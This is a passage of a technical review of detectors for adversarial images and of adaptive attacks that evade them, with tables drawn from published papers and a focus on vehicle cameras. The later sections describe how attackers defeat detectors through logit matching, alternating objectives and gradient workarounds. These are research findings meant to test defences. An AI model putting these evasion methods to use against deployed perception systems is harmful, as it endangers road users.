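Another detection method alters the late components and checks whether the classifier's label changes. In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) observe that attack noise lies mostly in the least significant components and that many attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels. Their algorithm, PERT, therefore projects an image onto the principal components, adds random noise to the last 1,000 or so coefficients, and turns the result back into an image. If the classifier gives this copy a different label, PERT raises an alarm. Otherwise it makes another copy, up to a fixed limit.

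Yadav and colleagues tested PERT on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. Two of them, L-BFGS and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), search for a very small change that alters the label. The third column below uses settings that produce more false alarms, to match those of a faster version called APERT.

| Images flagged | PERT, 5 copies | PERT, 25 copies | PERT, looser settings | APERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
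| Clean | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.0–5.4% | 4.5–5.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 50.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 55.0% | 75.1% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| L-BFGS | 89.2% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| C&W | 96.5% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.1% |

The variance screen and PERT use the same components but have nearly opposite strengths. The variance screen caught the fast gradient sign method every time, but that attack is among the hardest for PERT to detect. The minimal C&W attack is the easiest for PERT because it changes the image as little as possible, leaving it just past a decision boundary, where random noise easily moves it back. A larger change can push the image so far past the boundary that random noise seldom returns it.

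Small differences in these percentages mean little. Yadav and colleagues report two detection rates for the fast gradient sign method with 10 copies and 1,000 altered coefficients, 63.5% in one table and 69.4% in another. Altering more coefficients can also worsen performance. With 20 copies, going from 1,000 to 1,500 coefficients raised false alarms from 1.9% to 2.5% and slightly reduced detection of this attack.

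Cost is the larger problem, because every copy requires another run of the classifier. PERT can stop early when the label changes, but a clean image usually goes through all 25 copies, and nearly all images in ordinary driving are clean. APERT, short for adaptive PERT, reduces the number. After k copies it computes the ratio

q₁q₂…q_k / [(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_k)],

where qⱼ measures how much the classifier's output moved on copy j. It raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds an upper threshold and passes the image when the ratio falls below a lower one. A changed label also triggers an alarm. "Adaptive" refers only to the number of copies. The attacker in this test is still unaware of the detector.

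APERT needed 2.4 to 3.4 copies on average to accept a clean image. On a single-core 2.3 GHz processor, it took 0.61 to 0.70 seconds per image, compared with 4.1 to 4.8 seconds for PERT. A vehicle processing 20 frames a second has 0.05 seconds per frame. Dedicated hardware would be faster, but a road perception model is also far larger than a CIFAR-10 classifier. At that frame rate, a false positive rate of 5% would mean one false alarm per second. These alarms would probably cluster on ambiguous scenes, such as a half-hidden sign, because clean images near a boundary also change label easily.

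### Fourier spectra of images and feature maps

Harder and colleagues ran a broader test of Fourier statistics with five attacks. The fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent all use a fixed bound of ε = 0.03, or about 8 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool and C&W minimise the change instead. DeepFool moves towards the nearest decision boundary and stops as soon as the label flips.

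Harder and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They then attacked the test images that the network classified correctly and kept only the successful attacks, each paired with its original image. This gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for CIFAR-100. They used 80% of the pairs to build the detectors and 20% to test them.

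The simplest detector uses the Fourier magnitudes of the input image. Two others apply the Fourier transform to feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network's inner layers compute. One uses the magnitudes and the other uses the phases. Each cell in the table below gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, and the table includes a Mahalanobis detector for comparison.

| Attack | Image magnitudes | Feature-map magnitudes | Feature-map phases | Mahalanobis |
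| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 / 0.984 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.993 | 0.988 / 0.963 |
| Basic iterative | 0.978 / 0.941 | 1.000 / 0.995 | 0.999 / 0.967 | 0.993 / 0.813 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.979 / 0.951 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.996 / 0.976 | 0.986 / 0.821 |
| DeepFool | 0.606 / 0.622 | 0.803 / 0.910 | 0.922 / 0.844 | 0.846 / 0.953 |
| C&W | 0.561 / 0.546 | 0.777 / 0.930 | 0.933 / 0.840 | 0.846 / 0.947 |

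Image magnitudes work well for detecting the three bounded attacks but barely detect the two minimal ones, even though each detector was trained on thousands of examples of the attack it was tested on. Image phases were useless for every attack, with results between 50% and 53%. Phases were informative only inside the network, where they gave the best results for DeepFool and C&W on CIFAR-10, but magnitudes and the Mahalanobis detector did better on CIFAR-100. For these two attacks on CIFAR-100, Harder and colleagues also switched to a different type of classifier and used only the last activation layer. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune the detector to it in this way.

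Harder and colleagues also tested detectors on attacks other than the ones used in training. Among the three bounded attacks, the image-magnitude detector lost almost no accuracy, with an AUC of at least 0.973 for every combination. Transfer between the two minimal attacks, C&W and DeepFool, was harder. The feature-map magnitude detector, trained on C&W and tested on DeepFool, had an AUC of 0.331, so it tended to rate attacked images as less suspicious than normal ones. The phase detector scored 0.909 on the same test. A Mahalanobis detector tuned on the basic iterative method fell to 0.200 against the fast gradient sign method, which is usually easier to detect. The tests kept the two groups of attacks separate, so the results don't cover a detector trained on a bounded attack and tested on a minimal one.

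The detectable changes lay mostly in the middle of the Fourier spectrum. For the basic iterative method, the two middle quarters of the frequency range gave AUCs of 0.980 and 0.985, each as good as the full spectrum. The lowest quarter gave 0.538 and the highest 0.590. A Fourier screen that checks only for excess energy at the highest frequencies would therefore miss most of the evidence.

### Smaller perturbations and larger images

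In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, the same group (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) used AutoAttack, a widely used package that runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. They applied it to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and reduced the perturbation bound ε step by step. Using only the Fourier magnitudes of the image, they report detection rates of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet at ε = 8/255.

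These two figures are true positive rates, although the paper calls them accuracies. The false positive rate has to be calculated from the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks flagged with the share of alarms that are correct. The calculation in the table assumes equal numbers of clean and attacked test images.

| Bound ε | CIFAR-10: attacks that succeed | Flagged | False alarms (calculated) | ImageNet: attacks that succeed | Flagged | False alarms (calculated) |
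| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 99.7% | 13% | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 77.3% | 41% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

On ImageNet, the 99.3% comes with false alarms on roughly three clean images in ten. At ε = 1/255 the detector is guessing.

On CIFAR-10, the attack weakens as it becomes harder to detect. At 1/255, only half of the attempts fool the classifier, so an attacker has a reason to use a larger, more visible change. On ImageNet, the attacker avoids this trade-off, because a change of 1/255, the smallest an 8-bit image file can store, still fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time. Using feature maps improved detection, but at this bound it still flagged only 69% of attacks, with a calculated false alarm rate of about 35%. Road camera images are closer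 in size to ImageNet photographs than to CIFAR-10 thumbnails, so the ImageNet columns are more relevant.

Lorenz and colleagues also ran the four attacks separately. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the image-magnitude detector had F1 scores of 94 and 91 for the two versions of projected gradient descent, but only 60 for FAB, which looks for a minimal change, and 64 for Square, which works without access to the network's internals. Random guessing gives about 50. Because the package stops at the first successful attack, and projected gradient descent rarely fails on an undefended network, the detector's high overall detection rate mostly reflects the attacks that are easiest to detect.

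The older comparison detectors did much worse here. The Mahalanobis detector had correctly classified 96% of CIFAR-10 images against projected gradient descent on VGG-16. Its F1 score was 49 against the AutoAttack versions of the same attack on a WideResNet, another convolutional network. The attacks and settings differed, but a near-perfect result on one network evidently does not necessarily carry over to another.

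Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of resolution in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They shrank ImageNet photographs to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, trained a WideResNet on each size, and gave the Fourier magnitudes to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. At ε = 8/255, the share of AutoAttack images that the forest missed fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128, as the mathematics predicts for regular patterns. The calculated false-alarm rate stayed between 33% and 39%.

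Higher resolution did not improve detection of minimal attacks. The detector missed 53%, 48% and 52% of DeepFool images at the three sizes, and between 41% and 48% of C&W images. Detection of the weakest AutoAttack images (ε = 1/255) also stayed close to chance at every size. A detector using feature maps caught about 94% of them, but its calculated false alarm rate rose from 16% at the two smaller sizes to 38% at 128 pixels.

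Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images too much to be realistic, which makes it a poor guide to practical threats. The argument is convincing for an attacker who can choose a smaller change. But their main measure, the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection, does not count false alarms, so a detector that flags every image would get the best possible score, 0%. In one of their tests, a logistic regression did flag every image. It missed no DeepFool images at 128 pixels, but its F1 score was 66.67, which is what flagging everything produces when half the images are clean. They left the main measure blank for that test.

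### Variance and uncertainty of predictions

Detectors can use statistics of the network's output instead of statistics of the image. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues measured the variance of a network's outputs over 50 runs with dropout. They also estimated how densely training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the last hidden layer. A logistic regression combining the two measures reached an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, and between 0.85 and 0.93 across their tasks.

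These results are more informative than the AUC alone suggests, because the harmless images included some with random noise, which the detector had to let pass along with the normal ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared attacked images only with clean ones, so a screen that reacted to any fine-grained change would have done equally well in their test. Camera sensor noise at night is a common harmless change of this kind.

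Feinman and colleagues use the variance to detect attacked images that the density estimate misses because they lie too close to training images of the wrong class. When they followed a few MNIST digits through the basic iterative method, the density estimate for the true class fell while the estimate for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. The 0.926 comes from combining both measures, so it doesn't show how well prediction variance works alone. At fifty runs per frame, a single camera recording 20 frames a second would also require 1,000 runs a second.

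In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) used street scenes and needed only one run of the network per image. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. For each pixel, they computed the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. They then averaged the entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class over the image, which gave a short list of numbers per image. These numbers describe uncertainty within one prediction, which takes less computation than variance across many predictions but is a different quantity.

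Maag and Fischer used images from Cityscapes, a collection of dense urban traffic scenes from German towns, reduced to 512 by 1,024 pixels. They trained a logistic regression on clean images and images altered by a single weak attack (ε = 2), then tested it on other attacks. Accuracy was as high as 100% for some attacks and stayed above 80% for all those that push pixels towards the least likely class. The most dangerous attack in their set removes pedestrians from the network's output and leaves everything else unchanged. It changed only about 15% of pixel labels, yet for one network the detector classified 96.89% of images correctly. However, the attack used a bound of about 25 steps, three times the usual 8, and a version with a smaller bound might be harder to detect.

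Untargeted iterative attacks often escaped detection because they made the network mislabel large areas as one of a few classes with low uncertainty. Such confident errors are possible under the mathematics. Maag and Fischer note that the average uncertainty then drops below that of clean images, so a second alarm for unusually low values could catch some of these cases.

The tests also included a printable patch, which was detected better on the network whose output it disrupted more. Failing to detect a patch that changes the output little is a reasonable way for a detector to fail, because such a patch also does less harm. However, the number of wrong pixels is a crude measure of danger, since a small pedestrian occupies few pixels.

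Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) ran a larger test in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, covering five networks and more attacks, but no patches. Detection accuracy averaged 89.36%, using the best of 40 thresholds for each case, chosen after seeing the results. A detector with one threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse. If errors were equally common on clean and attacked images, 89.36% accuracy would still mean about two false alarms a second on clean video at 20 frames a second.

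Two of the five networks were transformers, which cut an image into tiles and compare the tiles with one another. Attacks on them changed fewer pixels and were harder to detect. On the transformers, the logistic regression trained with examples of one attack clearly beat the methods trained only on clean images, but on DDRNet, a convolutional network, those methods did better. Maag and colleagues infer that on DDRNet the training attack carried little information about the others.

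### Where the older numbers stand

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies account for the gap between normal and attacked images on convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies account for it on vision transformers. Hendrycks and Gimpel's screen relies mainly on fine detail, so it may well be less sensitive to attacks on transformers. Their AUC of 0.93 was measured on small images with classifiers from 2016, and it would be risky to assume the same figure for a current perception model.

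Recent detectors for transformers, such as *Protego* (2025), tend to draw on the network itself. *Protego*'s test uses ImageNet and three pre-trained vision transformers. Its baselines include local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an image's neighbours are spaced in feature space. That baseline had reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in Harder and colleagues' comparison, but its F1 scores on ImageNet under AutoAttack were only 45 to 61.

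*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) uses both of Harder and colleagues' image-only Fourier detectors as baselines for detecting attacks on super-resolution networks, which enlarge an image and fill in missing detail. These networks add high frequencies by design, so a detector has to distinguish this intended detail from detail caused by an attack. Vehicle cameras pose a similar difficulty because many sharpen, denoise and compress each frame before it reaches a network.

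### From thumbnails to a road camera

In a CIFAR-10 picture, one object fills most of the frame, and the attacks change the whole image. On the road, an attacker may alter only a distant sign, and a whole-frame statistic then dilutes the signal, as it does for a small patch. Screening small tiles separately would reduce this dilution, but a 1,920-by-1,080 frame contains about 2,000 tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, so a false positive rate of 1% per tile would produce about 20 false alarms per frame.

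The clean images in these tests are also unusually easy. Harder and colleagues discarded every clean image that VGG-16 misclassified, which was 17% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 28% of the CIFAR-100 test set. A vehicle cannot discard its difficult frames, and these may be the ones with unusual statistics.

The tests also use too few clean images. Lorenz and colleagues used about 300 attacked images per setting and presumably as many clean ones. Even if a screen missed none of 300 attacked images, its true miss rate could be 1%. At 20 frames a second, a limit of one false alarm an hour means flagging at most one clean frame in 72,000, and a test set of even a few thousand photographs is too small to confirm that rate.

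The detectors also differ in how much information about the attack was used to train them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's variance detector and PERT need only clean images, so their results cannot depend on having trained on the right attack. Maag and Fischer trained on one attack and tested on others, which comes closer to what a defender faces. Most of the highest Fourier results come from detectors trained on the same attack, network and image set as in the test, so they are best read as upper limits.

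Failures under such favourable conditions are more likely to carry over to the road than successes. A detector using the image's Fourier magnitudes could not find C&W perturbations in small, clean images, even after training on thousands of examples of that attack, and increasing the image size from 32 to 128 pixels a side made little difference. Rain, sensor noise and compression in road images are unlikely to make detection easier.

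## Tests against attackers who know the detector

Researchers imitate an adaptive attacker by combining the attacker's two aims, misleading the perception model and passing the detector, into one objective and searching for an image that meets it. Finding such an image proves that the detector can fail, but a failed search is harder to interpret because the objective or the search method may be at fault.

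### One objective for the model and the detector

Most of these searches use gradient descent, changing the pixels step by step to lower the objective. The obvious objective is a weighted sum,

L(x′) = f(x′) + λ·g(x′), with x′ within ε of x.

Here f is negative when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, g is negative when the image passes the detector, and λ sets their relative weight.

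Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain how minimizing this sum can favor a failed attack. Suppose λ = 1 and the search is comparing two altered images. Image A has f = 1 and g = −6, and image B has f = −0.5 and g = −0.5. Only B is a successful attack, since the model still classifies A correctly. But the search picks A because its sum is lower, at −5 compared with −1 for B. It has used its limited pixel change to lower a detector score that already passed, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. A smaller λ would fix this example, but nobody knows the right value in advance, and a value that works at the start of a search may not work at the end.

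*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The sum above is inconsistent, so even a perfect search would return the wrong image. A tester who used only this sum would report that the detector had withstood an adaptive attack.

Carlini and Wagner often avoid the problem by treating the alarm as one more class. Their attack works on logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. To the N ordinary logits they add one with the value

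(D + 1) × (the largest ordinary logit),

where D is the detector's output, positive for an alarm. If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.25, the alarm class scores 10 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An ordinary attack on this enlarged classifier then has to beat the alarm class along with every other rival, and it gains nothing by pushing the alarm class further down once another rival is ahead of it.

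Bryniarski and colleagues instead switch between the two aims. At each step, the search lowers f if the model does not yet give the target answer, and g if it does. A second version also removes from each step the part that would disturb the other quantity. If a is the gradient to follow and b is the other gradient, the step uses

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b.

With a = (3, 4) and b = (0, 1), this leaves (3, 0), and small steps in that direction don't affect the other quantity. Neither version is always better. Against one detector that uses a network's internal activations, the simple switch succeeded on 83% of images and the second version on 37%.

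### When the search breaks down

Gradient descent fails if the gradient carries no useful information, which happens easily with detectors. An alarm threshold is a step function, so its gradient is zero on either side of the step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this problem and two related causes: randomness in the defence, and very long chains of computation that make gradients vanish or explode.

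Attackers can work around each kind of broken gradient. If a step in the computation has no useful gradient, they run the real step forwards but use the gradient of a smooth substitute when working backwards. If the defence uses randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws. If the computation is a long chain, they rewrite the problem in terms of other variables. Athalye and colleagues used these methods to examine nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. One of the seven was the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, for which accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% when attackers could change each pixel value by up to about 8 on a 255-point scale. Adversarial training, which did not rely on broken gradients, kept 47% accuracy under the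 same limit.

They also list signs that a search has failed. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or an attacker without access to the model may beat one with full access. Random guessing may find adversarial images that the gradient search missed. Allowing larger changes may not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes may still fail on some images. If the search works, a less restricted attacker should do better, and one allowed unlimited changes should always succeed.

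By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences were also running adaptive tests on them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Nearly all 13 had been published with an adaptive test, but many of those tests reused an attack designed for an older defence. No single attack worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

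Adapting an attack to a known detector can be very simple. One of the ten detection methods in Carlini and Wagner's study blurs an image with a 3-by-3 average before classifying it. The blur undid 80% of minimal attacks by an attacker unaware of it. But averaging is equivalent to an extra layer at the front of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, they needed no larger a change to the image than before.

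### Three defences built on principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector perfectly separated attacked MNIST digits from clean ones. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference and traced it to the black borders of the images, where ordinary attacks add a little grey. The last 74 of the 784 principal components together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images because they consist almost entirely of these border pixels. The detector starts at the 700th coefficient, so 74 of its roughly 85 coefficients measure little besides the border. An attacker can avoid most of the signal by leaving the border unchanged.

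On CIFAR-10, which has no black border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and those altered by their own minimal attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUC of 0.928 for attacks with many small steps, but the tests differed. Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each coefficient over the whole test set and gave no AUC. Their attack also makes much smaller changes. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average change had a total length of 0.169, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is about 0.003 per value, or less than one step out of 255. The result shows that the screen misses very small changes, but it may still catch larger ones.

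Size matters less against an attacker who knows the screen, because Carlini and Wagner found that they could create adversarial images by changing only the leading components. Such an image has the same late coefficients as the clean original, and therefore the same score. A threshold that flags 1% of clean images will flag the altered copies of those same images, so the AUC is 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own adaptive search had nearly always failed, so most of the screen's apparent strength came from the objective they chose for that search.

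A defence by Bhagoji and co-workers allows an estimate of how much larger a change must be if it avoids the late components, although the defence is a classifier rather than a detector. It keeps only the first K components of each MNIST digit, so an attack can work only through those K. Carlini and Wagner built 26 versions, with K from 9 to 784. The version that was hardest to attack kept 25 components, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the version that kept all 784. However, almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to attack than the 25-component version, because Bhagoji and co-workers had used a simpler type of network.

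When Carlini and Wagner instead turned the reduced digits back into images and gave them to a convolutional network, the reduction did not make the network more robust. Having to avoid the late components therefore makes that network hardly any more difficult to attack. They tested this only on MNIST, so the result could differ for photographs.

The third defence, by Li and Li, applies PCA to the feature maps of a network's inner layers. A chain of simple classifiers checks the layers in turn, and an image passes only if every classifier accepts it. Li and Li had reported that on ImageNet the first classifier caught 80% of attacks made with the older L-BFGS method, with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which did not require knowledge of the detector, the first classifier flagged 62% of attacked and 37% of clean MNIST digits, and 56% of attacked and 40% of clean CIFAR-10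 images. Because every classifier can reject an image, the false positive rate of the whole chain was higher, at 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, where they cite other work suggesting that attacks are easier.

### Dropout variance and other tests with noise

Feinman and colleagues' detector, which uses dropout variance, was the hardest to evade. Carlini and Wagner ran it with 30 random versions of the network per image and an alarm threshold of 0.02. It flagged 96% of simple attacks on MNIST, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean digits. It also flagged 75% of MNIST digits and 95% of CIFAR-10 images altered by their stronger attack, which was also not designed to evade the detector.

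Carlini and Wagner then tried the objective with the alarm as an extra class, and the detector still caught 60%. The variance is computed from probabilities that can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight in the objective worked throughout the search. Their second objective left the variance out. It took several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for an image that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. If every version agrees, the variance is low. This attack succeeded on 98% of images.

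The attack did require larger changes to the images. The average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice it, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where they could not. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 1.1 shifts each color value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner consider this detection method the only one of the ten that they did not break completely, and they call randomness the most promising direction for future work.

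Keeping the details of the detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two randomised networks on different parts of the MNIST training data and attacked one with images designed for the other. The attack worked for 90% of the images, and making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%. They ran a similar test on the density estimate, the other half of Feinman and colleagues' detector. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, evaded it on MNIST with changes no larger than an attacker with full knowledge needed. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more typical on the density estimate than their originals did, so no evasion was necessary.

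A related detector by Roth et al. adds noise to the image and measures how the logits change. Its score for a rival class is in effect the sum of how far the noise shifts the logits toward that class and how confident the model was before the noise was added. Tramèr et al. found that each standard attack makes one of these terms unusually large. Minimal-perturbation attacks stop near a decision boundary, which raises the first term, while projected gradient descent raises the second by making the model more confident than it is on normal images.

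An attack that lands in between should therefore pass. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image of another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the clean one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the images. Roth and co-workers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for that setting. A more computationally intensive version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, flagged 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over noise while matching the logits, detection fell to 0%. The same approach would probably work against PERT, which also depends on attacked images lying close to a boundary.

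Attackers can also match features inside the network. Against another defence, Tramèr and colleagues matched an attack image's VGG features to those of a clean image from another class, and succeeded every time. Kernel PCA screens have the same weakness, although they did not test one. They note that matching, at least of logits, is hard on adversarially trained networks.

### Wavelets, neighbouring pixels and a sparse transform

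Two of the detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked use image statistics much like those used to screen vehicle camera inputs. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) runs an image through two classifiers, one of which begins with a wavelet transform, and raises an alarm if their outputs differ too much. SPAM, a method for detecting hidden messages in images, records how often each difference between adjacent pixels follows another. Attack noise changes these counts even when it is invisible.

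The table gives the share of images that the attacker made the model assign to a chosen wrong class without raising an alarm. A bound of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps out of 255, and 0.031 is about 8.

| Detector and images | Bound | Success in the original test | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SID, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
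| SID, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | not given | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM, ImageNet | 0.01 | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |
| SPAM, ImageNet | 0.031 | 3% | 100% | 62% |

At a 50% false positive rate, a detector rejects half of all clean images, which is too many for use in a vehicle. Even at this setting, more than half of the attacks succeeded in every row. Attacks against SPAM succeeded 54% and 62% of the time, so the detector flagged attacked images about as often as clean ones, or less often.

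The original SPAM detector combined its statistics in a way that has no gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that final stage with a small neural network. They therefore tested the neighbouring-pixel statistics against an informed attacker, but not the exact published detector. The statistics matter more for judging this family of detectors.

Another defence keeps only the largest coefficients of an image's discrete cosine transform, which is closely related to the Fourier transform, and rebuilds the image from them before classifying it. Bafna and colleagues designed it for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, and tested it on attacks made for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the transform and the network together. This took little extra work because every step had a usable gradient. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels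 per MNIST digit, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

### The wavelet mask on images of people

The wavelet defence of Zhang and colleagues is closer to street conditions because it protects an object detector from visible patches and patterned clothing. It blurs every region where the wavelet details exceed a threshold at one or more levels.

A single setting doesn't suit all objects, since three levels may pick up the pattern on a nearby person's shirt but blur a distant person out of the picture. Zhang and colleagues run the object detector on four copies of the image, one unmasked and the others masked with one, two and three levels. They then merge the boxes from all four and drop duplicates. A person detected in any copy counts as found, so an attacker who wants to hide someone has to succeed in all four. Succeeding in one copy could be enough for an attacker who wants to create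 a phantom pedestrian, but the main experiments do not test this.

The tests used four attacks that hide people. AdvPatch is a square patch on a flat board, and AdvTshirt is a larger patch on a shirt that creases as the wearer moves. AdvTexture covers the whole garment with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers it with patches of four camouflage colours. The patches were added to photographs from the Inria Person collection, and the clothing to computer-generated people. All images were 416 pixels square. The main measure was AP for people, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

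Each attack had three adaptive versions. The direct version follows the gradient through the mask and the object detector. The loss version adds a penalty on the squared wavelet details. The range version limits the pattern's brightness to between 0.415 and 0.585, a range of 0.17, so that the pattern stays below the threshold at every level. The results for AdvPatch on Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, were as follows:

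| Defence | AP, direct | AP, loss | AP, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask with a standard object detector | 71.68 | 71.85 | 58.78 |
| Mask with an adversarially trained one | 90.04 | 88.00 | 92.71 |

The worst cases are thus 58.78 and 88.00, but the first row shows one of the warning signs described above. The direct attack can use the whole brightness scale, so it can produce every pattern that the range attack can. If the direct search had worked properly, it would have pushed AP to 58.78 or lower, but it stopped at 71.68. A likely reason is that the mask's threshold is a step function, so the gradient passes through the blur but carries no information about how to avoid being marked.

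The loss attack has a different weakness, which is that it penalises all wavelet detail, even detail already below the threshold. It can therefore waste perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues describe. Penalising only the amount above the threshold would make a better test. None of the three attacks targeted changes of hue, which the mask cannot detect. The figure of 88.00 is therefore best read as the lowest AP anyone has yet reached against this defence, and the true worst case is unknown.

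### What the mask adds and what adversarial training adds

The adversarially trained object detector came from earlier work by Li and co-workers, who trained it on perturbations of up to 8 steps out of 255. Zhang and colleagues report AP for each defence alone and for both together, always under their strongest adaptive attack against that defence. "AT" in the table stands for adversarial training.

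| Attack | No defence | Mask only | AT only | AT and mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| AdvCaT | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

Against AdvTshirt, nearly all the protection comes from the mask, and adversarial training adds less than two points. AdvCaT's camouflage colours limit the contrast, so the mask alone is almost useless against it, while adversarial training alone recovers 39 points. Against AdvTexture, the mask adds about 16 points to a standard object detector but 41 to an adversarially trained one.

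Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. They found that patterns that fool the adversarially trained object detector have larger wavelet amplitudes than ordinary image patches at every level they measured. Because faint patterns no longer work, an attacker has to use a strong one, which is easier for the mask to find.

When the mask is the only defense, an attacker who knows about it can lower average precision (AP) much further. AP with the mask was 83.75 against an AdvPatch made for an undefended object detector, but 58.78 against an adaptive version made with knowledge of the mask. When adversarial training was added, the adaptive version lowered AP only from 93.21 to 88.00.

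When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelet transform with a Fourier transform, AP against AdvPatch fell from 88.00 to 55.50. With a cosine transform, it fell to 55.39. Adversarial training with no mask had given 55.46, so these two transforms added almost nothing. The wavelet version did better because it preserves the location of the detail and can therefore blur just the patch.

The number of levels and the threshold matter less. With a single level and no merging of copies, AP was 75.67, and adding a fourth or fifth level to the full version raised AP by at most half a point. Thresholds from 0.15 to 0.20 gave AP between 86.9 and 88.0, while 0.05 gave 71.21 and 0.30 gave 80.91. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.17 from these AdvPatch results, so the AdvPatch figure may be slightly too high.

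Other object detectors scored lower. With both defences, the average AP over the four attacks was 68.69 for Faster R-CNN, 56.23 for FCOS and 57.81 for YOLOv8. Part of the YOLOv8 shortfall is unrelated to the attacks, because the adversarially trained version reached only about 66 AP on clean images. RF-DETR, a more recent design, was tested with the mask but without adversarial training, and the mask raised its AP against AdvPatch from 72.74 to 89.24.

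### Entropy and gradient masks

Zhang and colleagues compared their mask with several other defences. Two of these, like the mask, use a simple statistic to find suspicious regions. Jedi marks regions of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied and hard to predict. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) marks regions where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN, first with standard training and then with adversarial training.

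| Attack | Jedi | LGS | Wavelet mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPatch | 64.40 / 72.04 | 24.76 / 63.27 | 58.78 / 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt | 27.36 / 30.17 | 3.51 / 35.41 | 60.16 / 62.04 |
| AdvTexture | 2.30 / 28.59 | 3.91 / 44.63 | 15.86 / 70.08 |
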